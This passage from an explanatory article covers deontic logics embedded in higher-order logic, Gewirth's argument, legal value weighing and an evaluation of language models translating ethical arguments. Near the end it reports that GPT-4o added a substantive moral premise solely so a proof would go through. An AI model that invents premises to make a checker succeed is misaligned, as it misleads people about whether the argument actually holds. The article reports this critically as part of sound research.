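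Weakening transitivity just enough to allow for differences too small to notice does not remove the contradiction between the judgments. The result can also depend on what "best" means. If a best world is merely one that no other world beats, transitivity alone produces the contradiction only when the number of worlds is finite.

### Ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a dyadic deontic logic in which facts can trigger obligations. For each world, it distinguishes the alternatives that are possible in principle from those that are still open. An ideal obligation is what ought to happen among the alternatives possible in principle, and an actual obligation is what ought to happen among those still open. Suppose the company cannot undo the unlawful processing but can still choose whether to erase Peter's data. Lawful processing is then an ideal obligation. Because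 the processing is unlawful in every world still open, the second norm applies and erasure is an actual obligation.

In *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018) embedded Carmo and Jones's logic in higher-order logic and proved the embedding faithful. They also describe the logic as immune to Chisholm's puzzle and its relatives. But the mathematician Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen objected that one of the conditions Carmo and Jones place on obligations conflicts with the others.

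The logic does not rank worlds. It specifies what is obligatory in each context, where a context is a set of worlds. Two of its conditions are:

- **Narrowing:** what is obligatory in a context remains obligatory in any smaller context where it is still possible.
- **Widening:** if *p* is obligatory in a context, then in any larger context it is obligatory that either *p* holds or the world lies outside the original context.

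Suppose there are three possible worlds. In world 1 the company processes the data lawfully, in world 2 it does so unlawfully and erases the data, and in world 3 it does so unlawfully and keeps the data. Lawful processing is obligatory, so world 1 is obligatory. By narrowing, world 1 is still obligatory when only worlds 1 and 2 are available. Widening to all three worlds then makes "world 1 or world 3" obligatory. Narrowing to worlds 2 and 3, where the processing was unlawful, makes world 3 obligatory, so the company must keep the data. The same argument with worlds 2 and 3 swapped shows that the company must also erase the data.

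Carmo and Jones designed their logic for reasoning about what ought to be done after a duty has been violated, but it produces conflicting duties in that situation. Proving that the logic's embedding is faithful does not remove the conflict, because a faithful embedding reproduces any faults in the logic. Carmo and Jones published a revised version of the logic in 2022.

### Norms as rules without truth values

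Input/output logic, introduced by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre in 2000, treats a norm as a rule for turning facts into obligations. The rule (*a*, *x*) means "given *a*, *x* is obligatory", and it is neither true nor false. Take two rules about erasing data:

- (unlawful, erase)
- (withdrawn, erase), for cases where the customer has withdrawn consent

The simplest operation, out₁, collects everything that follows logically from the facts, applies every rule whose condition is in that collection, and adds everything that follows from the results. Given the fact "unlawful", it returns "erase". But if the company knows only that one of the two conditions holds, and not which, out₁ does not return "erase", because neither "unlawful" nor "withdrawn" follows from "unlawful or withdrawn".

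The operation out₂ can reason by cases. It applies the rules to every complete description of the world that fits the facts and keeps only the results common to all. At least one of the conditions is true in each description, so out₂ returns "erase".

Both operations handle the original data protection example. The rules are (⊤, lawful), (¬lawful, erase) and (lawful, ¬erase), and the input is ¬lawful. The output contains "lawful" and "erase" but not "¬erase", because lawful processing is a duty here, not a fact, and so does not trigger the third rule. Unlike system E, input/output logic derives the duty to erase directly from the violation. Another operation, out₄, feeds its results back in as input. This is useful for chains of duties, but here it would trigger the third rule and bring back the contradiction.

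A shallow embedding defines formulas by their truth conditions, so it cannot directly represent rules that have none. Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *I/O Logic in HOL*, describe an early attempt that failed. They represented each condition as a plain truth value and "*f* follows from *a*" as *a* → *f*. Since HOL has only two truth values, "unlawful or withdrawn" was always identical to one of its two parts. The rule for that part therefore applied, and out₁ wrongly returned "erase". They fixed this by representing conditions as functions from worlds to truth values, as in modal logic. If one world has only unlawful processing and another only withdrawn consent, "unlawful or withdrawn" differs from both of its parts, and the model finder quickly found such a case. This version still only approximated out₁, because it combined at most three results at a time.

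*I/O Logic in HOL* (2019), by Benzmüller, Farjami and colleagues, embeds out₂ and out₄ in higher-order logic indirectly, through modal logic. Makinson and van der Torre had shown that both can be expressed in modal logic by translating each rule (*a*, *x*) as *a* → □*x*. An obligation *x* is in the output if □*x* follows from the translated rules and the facts, and *x* also follows from the right-hand sides of the rules. The second condition matters when the facts contradict each other, since □*x* would then follow for every *x*. Because modal logic already had a faithful embedding, the new embeddings are also faithful, as long as there are finitely many rules and facts. Benzmüller and colleagues used out₂ to formalize a case of two drunk drivers, one of whom happens to kill a child. One of the rules is a contrary-to-duty obligation that a driver who will not drive carefully should stay put.

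Ali Farjami and others have since given the rules a semantics of their own. *Subordination Algebras as Semantic Environment of Input/Output Logic* (2022) starts from an algebra, here a collection of propositions ordered by implication, and adds a second relation that connects *a* to *x* when *x* is obligatory given *a*. In a subordination algebra, this relation obeys much the same laws as out₂. For example, if *x* and *y* are each obligatory given *a*, then so is "*x* and *y*". The paper suggests that this could help in designing legal reasoners that handle large sets of rules. *Obligations and permissions, algebraically* (De Domenico, Farjami and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to several kinds of permission and to non-classical logics. It represents outputs as modal operators, so that properties of a set of norms correspond to modal axioms.

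### What the EU AI Act demands of a logic

Real legislation requires more than a logic for violated duties. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, examined the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence to find out which logical notions it uses. They suggest a logic for each:

| Notion | Example in the Act | Suitable logic |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation, prohibition, permission | "shall", "shall not", "may" | Standard deontic logic |
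| Contrary-to-duty obligation | Providers must correct or withdraw high-risk systems that break the rules | Carmo and Jones's logic or system E |
| Duties of particular agents | Providers must have a quality management system | STIT ("seeing to it that") |
| Belief | A provider "has reason to consider" that a system breaks the rules | Epistemic logic |
| Time | Importers must check a system before selling it | Temporal logic |
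| Exceptions | Police may use live biometric identification in public only for listed purposes | Non-monotonic logic, where new information can cancel a conclusion |
| Vagueness | "strictly necessary" | Fuzzy logic, which has degrees of truth |

The contrary-to-duty obligations closely resemble the data protection example. Article 16 requires providers to make their high-risk systems comply with the Act, and Article 20 requires corrective action if a system does not comply. To complete Chisholm's pattern, Lawniczak and Benzmüller add that the provider of a compliant system must not take corrective action. They acknowledge that "need not" might be a better reading. That reading removes the contradiction in SDL, but SDL would still imply, oddly, that providers in every ideal world correct systems that already comply.

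Other cases are harder. Under Article 36, when an organisation that certifies AI systems stops meeting its requirements, the authority that supervises it must restrict or withdraw its status. A logic for this case has to record which agent has which duty, and perhaps also when the requirements applied.

Lawniczak and Benzmüller used Carmo and Jones's logic to formalize parts of Article 5, which bans certain AI practices, and some contrary-to-duty obligations. The tools handled these correctly. In one test, a prover derived that the provider of a non-compliant system must inform the authorities, and the model finder refuted an obligation to kill everyone.

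Adding agents caused further difficulties. An embedding of a temporal STIT logic apparently ran into the same problem as Meder's, since the model finder found no model for it. Lawniczak and Benzmüller then extended Carmo and Jones's logic in two ways. Giving each type of agent its own obligation operator worked for contrary-to-duty cases, but did not allow duties to depend on an agent's other characteristics. A single operator that takes the agent as an input was more flexible, but it handled contrary-to-duty cases poorly. The model finder found only models with one world for it, and one world cannot contain both the fulfilment of a duty and its violation.

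The experiments did not cover belief, time, exceptions or vagueness. Under Article 20, a provider who has reason to believe that a system breaks the rules must act immediately. Formalizing this requirement fully would require a logic that handles violated duties, agents, beliefs and time together.

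## Formalizing an ethical theory and legal cases

Before the AI Act study, David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had combined several logics to formalize a theory from moral philosophy. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. His Principle of Generic Consistency requires people to act in accord with these rights. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller published a machine-checked version of the argument in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018). In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), they explain that they chose the argument to test their method, not to defend Gewirth.

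### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth reasons from the viewpoint of a person who is acting:

1. I act for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard this purpose as good, in the sense that I consider it worth achieving.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a claim right to them, which means that others have duties towards me.
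6. I have this right simply because I am an agent, so every agent has it.

Freedom here means controlling one's own behaviour through unforced choice. Well-being covers whatever a person needs to act successfully, from life and health to education. "Good" in step 2 is not a moral term, since even a burglar regards the burglary as good in this sense, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* points out. The entry notes that, strictly speaking, the argument shows only that every rational agent must hold that all agents have these rights.

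### Combining the logics

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller represented obligations in Carmo and Jones's logic, which has conditional obligations of the form O(*p*/*q*). They added quantifiers over purposes and properties because step 3 concerns every purpose.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used a logic of context by the philosopher David Kaplan to handle the word "I". The sentence "I am here now" is true whenever somebody says it, although the speaker could have been elsewhere. Kaplan explains this by making truth depend on a context as well as a world. In the formalization, a context consists of a speaker and the world in which that person speaks. A sentence counts as true a priori if, in every context, it is true at the world of that context. They use this notion to express Gewirth's claim that every agent must accept each step of his argument.

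They define a right as an obligation on others not to interfere:

RightTo *a* P := O(∀*b*.¬InterferesWith *b* (P*a*))

*a* has a right to property P if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with *a*'s having P. Gewirth's own notion of a right is broader, because it also requires people to help those who cannot secure freedom and well-being for themselves, as long as the helper can do so without giving up something comparable.

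### The missing premises

Gewirth's stated premises were not enough for a valid proof. The commented proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, identifies the premises that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add or make explicit:

- Anyone who is an agent from one person's viewpoint is an agent from everyone's viewpoint.
- If something is possible, then it ought to be the case, given that it is a priori good for someone.
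- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is no longer possible.

The third premise strengthens Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". Kant's principle implies only that a duty can be fulfilled, while Gewirth needs the claim that others ought to keep it possible to fulfil. Gewirth's book contains a passage to that effect.

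With these premises, the proof gets from step 4 to step 5 as follows. My freedom and well-being are a priori good for me, so I ought to have them. It therefore ought to be possible for me to have them, so nobody ought to interfere, which by definition means that I have a claim right to them.

Isabelle/HOL verifies the whole proof in under a second. The model finder found a model with two worlds, which shows that the axioms are consistent. In the 2018 version, each agent claims the right only for themselves. In April 2019 Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger version, in which each agent must also accept that every other agent has the right. The stronger version needs no further moral premise, because the proof works for an arbitrary individual.

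The premise about interference is odd because it applies in both directions. If a landslide leaves a hiker with no chance of survival, the premise implies that somebody is interfering with the hiker.

### From "good for me" to "ought"

Two prominent critics of Gewirth attacked the step from necessary goods to rights. Alasdair MacIntyre objected that needing something is different from having a right to it, and that rights presuppose social rules that not every society has. Bernard Williams accepted that if I have the right simply as an agent, then so does everyone else. But he raised three objections to the claim that I have it, which Beyleveld, in *Williams' False Dilemma*, sets out and tries to answer:

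- My reasons for wanting my freedom are not in themselves reasons for anyone else.
- If wanting my freedom gave me a right to it, then wanting my particular projects to succeed should give me a right to that too.
- I can want others to leave me alone without laying down any rule about whether they may interfere.

In the formalization, the disputed step depends on the added premise about goodness:

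◇φ → O(φ / φ is a priori good for *a*)

In this formula, goodness is relative to a person, but obligation is not. The premise leads from what is good for Albert to what ought to be the case for Brenda as much as for Albert, a step Williams rejects in his first objection.

Deryck Beyleveld, Gewirth's best-known defender, replies that Albert cannot think of himself as the particular person he is without also thinking of himself as an agent, so whatever binds him as an agent also binds him as Albert. Since Brenda is an agent too, Beyleveld concludes that each must respect the other's freedom. The formalization cannot test this reply because its "ought" is already impersonal. A version with a separate "ought" for each person would be a better test, since Albert's reasons would then apply to Brenda only through an explicit premise.

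Another defense of Gewirth, *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, contends that both MacIntyre and Williams misrepresented his argument. A formal version of the argument can help with such disputes because both sides can point to the premise they mean.

### An unwanted theorem

The premise about goodness also has the unwanted consequence that anything possible is a priori good for every individual in every world. In Carmo and Jones's logic, O(φ/ψ) can be true only if φ and ψ are true together in some world. The premise therefore implies that if φ is possible, then φ is a priori good for *a* in some world. What is a priori good does not vary from world to world, so φ is a priori good for *a* in all of them.

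The verified proof relies on this consequence. It never uses steps 1 and 2, so it gives the right to every individual, including those that never act. An individual can also lack freedom and well-being, so the same proof with "lacks" in place of "has" gives every individual a right to lack them. This version of the argument therefore creates too many rights, as Williams predicted.

The model finder reported no problem, because Carmo and Jones's logic allows obligations to conflict. In *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller regard this tolerance as useful for reasoning with inconsistent information, but here it hid a mistake.

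A small change to the premise repairs it:

(◇φ ∧ φ is a priori good for *a*) → O(φ/⊤)

Something must now actually be good for *a* before it becomes obligatory. Steps 1 to 3 show that freedom and well-being are good for any agent, so Gewirth's conclusion still follows, but only for agents. The right to lack freedom no longer follows. LogiKEy's workflow includes a search for unwanted theorems, and neither a verified proof nor a consistency check can replace it.

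Gewirth believed that anyone who rejects his principle contradicts themselves. Even with this repair, the formal proof shows this only for those who accept the added premises, and someone who sides with Williams can reject the premise about goodness without contradiction.

In a 2014 proposal for AI safety, the computer scientist András Kornai suggested that a rational artificial general intelligence would be bound by Gewirth's principle and so would respect human rights. However, a machine could reason perfectly and still not accept the principle unless its designers also gave it the premises. *Safety without alignment* (2023) develops Kornai's idea and treats Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's work as the formal proof that the paper's authors had earlier called for, but describes much of the project as still a research plan.

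### Weighing values in property law

Courts often have to weigh conflicting values. Bertram Lomfeld analyses legal rules as rankings of such values. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld formalized this theory in *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY* (2020) and tested it on property disputes over wild animals.

Lomfeld arranges four basic values in two opposed pairs and assigns two legal principles to each value:

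| Basic value | Opposed to | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Security | Individual choice, responsibility |
| Security | Freedom | Stability, reliance |
| Utility | Equality | Efficiency, gain |
| Equality | Utility | Fairness, equity |

A legal rule then becomes a preference between principles that applies under certain conditions. If A ≺ B means that B outweighs A, a rule that permits a lockdown might be:

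(pandemic ∧ voluntary measures fail) ⇒ freedom to move ≺ health security

The theory's object logic ranks worlds from better to worse without numerical weights, much as system E does. The designer still has to decide what it means for principle B to outweigh principle A. One option is that every world that respects B is better than every world that respects A. Another is that for every world that respects A, there is a better one that respects B.

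Benzmüller and his co-authors required that adding another principle to the winning side never make it lose. The first option fails this requirement because some worlds that respect the added principle may be bad. They tested eight definitions in Isabelle/HOL and chose one of the second kind.

The chosen definition also settles whether several lesser values can jointly defeat a greater one, which legal theorists dispute. Under this definition, if stability outweighs choice and also outweighs gain, then it outweighs the two together. Benzmüller and colleagues write that they have no strong opinion on this property, and that they chose the definition partly because it is well documented and easy to encode.

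The formalization also simplifies Lomfeld's scheme by representing each principle as a set of basic values. Stability and efficiency both combine security with utility, so they become the same principle, and the formalization cannot describe a case in which the stable solution is inefficient.

### From a fox hunt to a ruling

The most famous wild animal case is *Pierson v. Post*, from New York in 1805. Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued, and the court ruled for Pierson, because merely chasing a wild animal does not make it the hunter's property.

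In Lomfeld's scheme, the case is a conflict between security and freedom. A ruling for Pierson promotes stability, because capture is a clear test of ownership. A ruling for Post would have promoted individual choice, by protecting hunters from interference once they have begun a chase. To reach the court's verdict, the theory needs a rule such as:

(wild animal ∧ not yet captured) ⇒ choice ≺ stability

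A prover can derive the ruling for Pierson from this rule, the facts of the case and a statement of which principle each ruling promotes, and the proof shows which value was decisive.

People have to supply the preference for stability as part of the theory's legal knowledge, since the provers do not discover it. The dissenting judge in *Pierson v. Post* would have ruled for the hunter. A theory with the opposite preference would support that verdict equally well, so the formalization makes the disagreement explicit but cannot resolve it.

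The modellers also devised the definition of "promotes". Given the facts, a decision promotes a principle if, in every better world, the court makes that decision exactly when some still better world respects the principle. This is hard to recognise as the word's ordinary meaning. Benzmüller and his co-authors arrived at it by repeatedly testing their model on the wild animal cases and correcting it. They compare the result to the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust general principles and particular judgments to each other until they agree.

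The model was adjusted to fit these cases, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that it would predict others. Lomfeld himself judged whether the formalization of his theory was adequate. That makes misunderstandings less likely, but an outside lawyer and new cases would be a stronger test.

### Who checks the formal text?

A prover cannot check whether a formula captures the intended meaning of a statute or a philosopher's theory. Vague terms make that harder to judge. *Pierson v. Post* depended on what counts as possessing a wild animal, and the court suggested that mortally wounding it might be enough if the hunter does not give up the chase. A formal theory has to specify which acts count as possession. With LogiKEy, a designer can define possession as capture, derive the consequences, then try mortal wounding instead and compare the results.

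This is an advantage over arguing about definitions in the abstract. But somebody still has to judge the results, and lawyers usually cannot read the code. Libal (2022) wrote in *Do Lawyers use Automated Reasoning?* that expert systems were the only commercial applications of legal reasoning software, and that even these were not widely used. He attributed this largely to the cost and difficulty of turning legal knowledge into code. The work requires both a lawyer and a programmer, and the more the programmer transforms the text, the less the lawyer can trust it. Laws also change, so somebody must be able to trace each formula back to the sentence it came from.

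Libal's solution is an online editor in which a lawyer marks up a legal text with templates for notions such as prohibition and exception, and the software turns the result into formulas. Libal considered the template languages too general for Benzmüller's shallow embeddings, so he proposed a looser translation into a logic with good tools, such as a form of first-order logic that runs in the programming language Prolog. The editor also translates the formulas back into English and displays them next to the original, so that a lawyer who knows no logic can compare the two. Libal tried the editor with a German data protection consultancy. His first impression was that a legal expert without technical training could use it and that the comparison helped with checking.

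Translating formulas back into English should catch many errors, such as a missing exception, but not all of them. Gewirth's added premise about goodness sounds harmless in English, and the fault appears only when someone works out how the formula behaves in Carmo and Jones's logic. Lawyers would therefore need to see a theory's consequences as well as its wording, for example by checking what it implies about cases they know.

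### Language models as translators

Language models could reduce the work of writing formal theories. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino tested this in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (January 2026) with two older models, GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model. Ali Farjami helped develop LogiKEy, so the study is not fully independent.

The test set contains 103 short arguments, 47 of them about bioethics. Each has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how the conclusion follows. In one, a patient severely confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. Its premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting well-being is good, and the conclusion is that one ought to give the treatment.

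The language model translates the argument into a given logic, and Isabelle/HOL checks the syntax and consistency of the result and searches for a proof. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times. The table shows how often this process ended in a proof:

| Logic | GPT-4o, all | DeepSeek, all | GPT-4o, bioethics | DeepSeek, bioethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
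| First-order logic | 40% | 43% | 13% | 15% |
| Standard deontic logic | 78% | 77% | 77% | 68% |
| System E | 51% | 60% | 38% | 53% |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | 75% | 61% | 83% | 66% |

First-order logic has no built-in notion of obligation, so the model has to add even simple principles, such as "whatever is obligatory is permitted". First-order logic did best on the ten common-sense arguments, scoring 80% with GPT-4o and 90% with DeepSeek. The richer logics caused more syntax errors, up to 19% for DeepSeek with Carmo and Jones's logic. These results support LogiKEy's premise that the best logic depends on the subject.

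A success means that Isabelle/HOL found a proof, possibly after the model had changed the explanation, so the results do not show that the translations were correct. In the fever example, only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a proof. GPT-4o had added that when a refusal is not autonomous, the duty to promote well-being by giving life-saving treatment takes precedence. This is a substantive moral principle that many doctors would accept, but the model added it because the proof needed it.

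Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also added premises until Gewirth's argument worked, but marked each one and explained why they needed it. Farjami and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate whether a person would find the added statements natural. Newer models would probably find more proofs, but this could simply mean that they are better at inventing premises. A person would still have to decide whether to accept each added premise.
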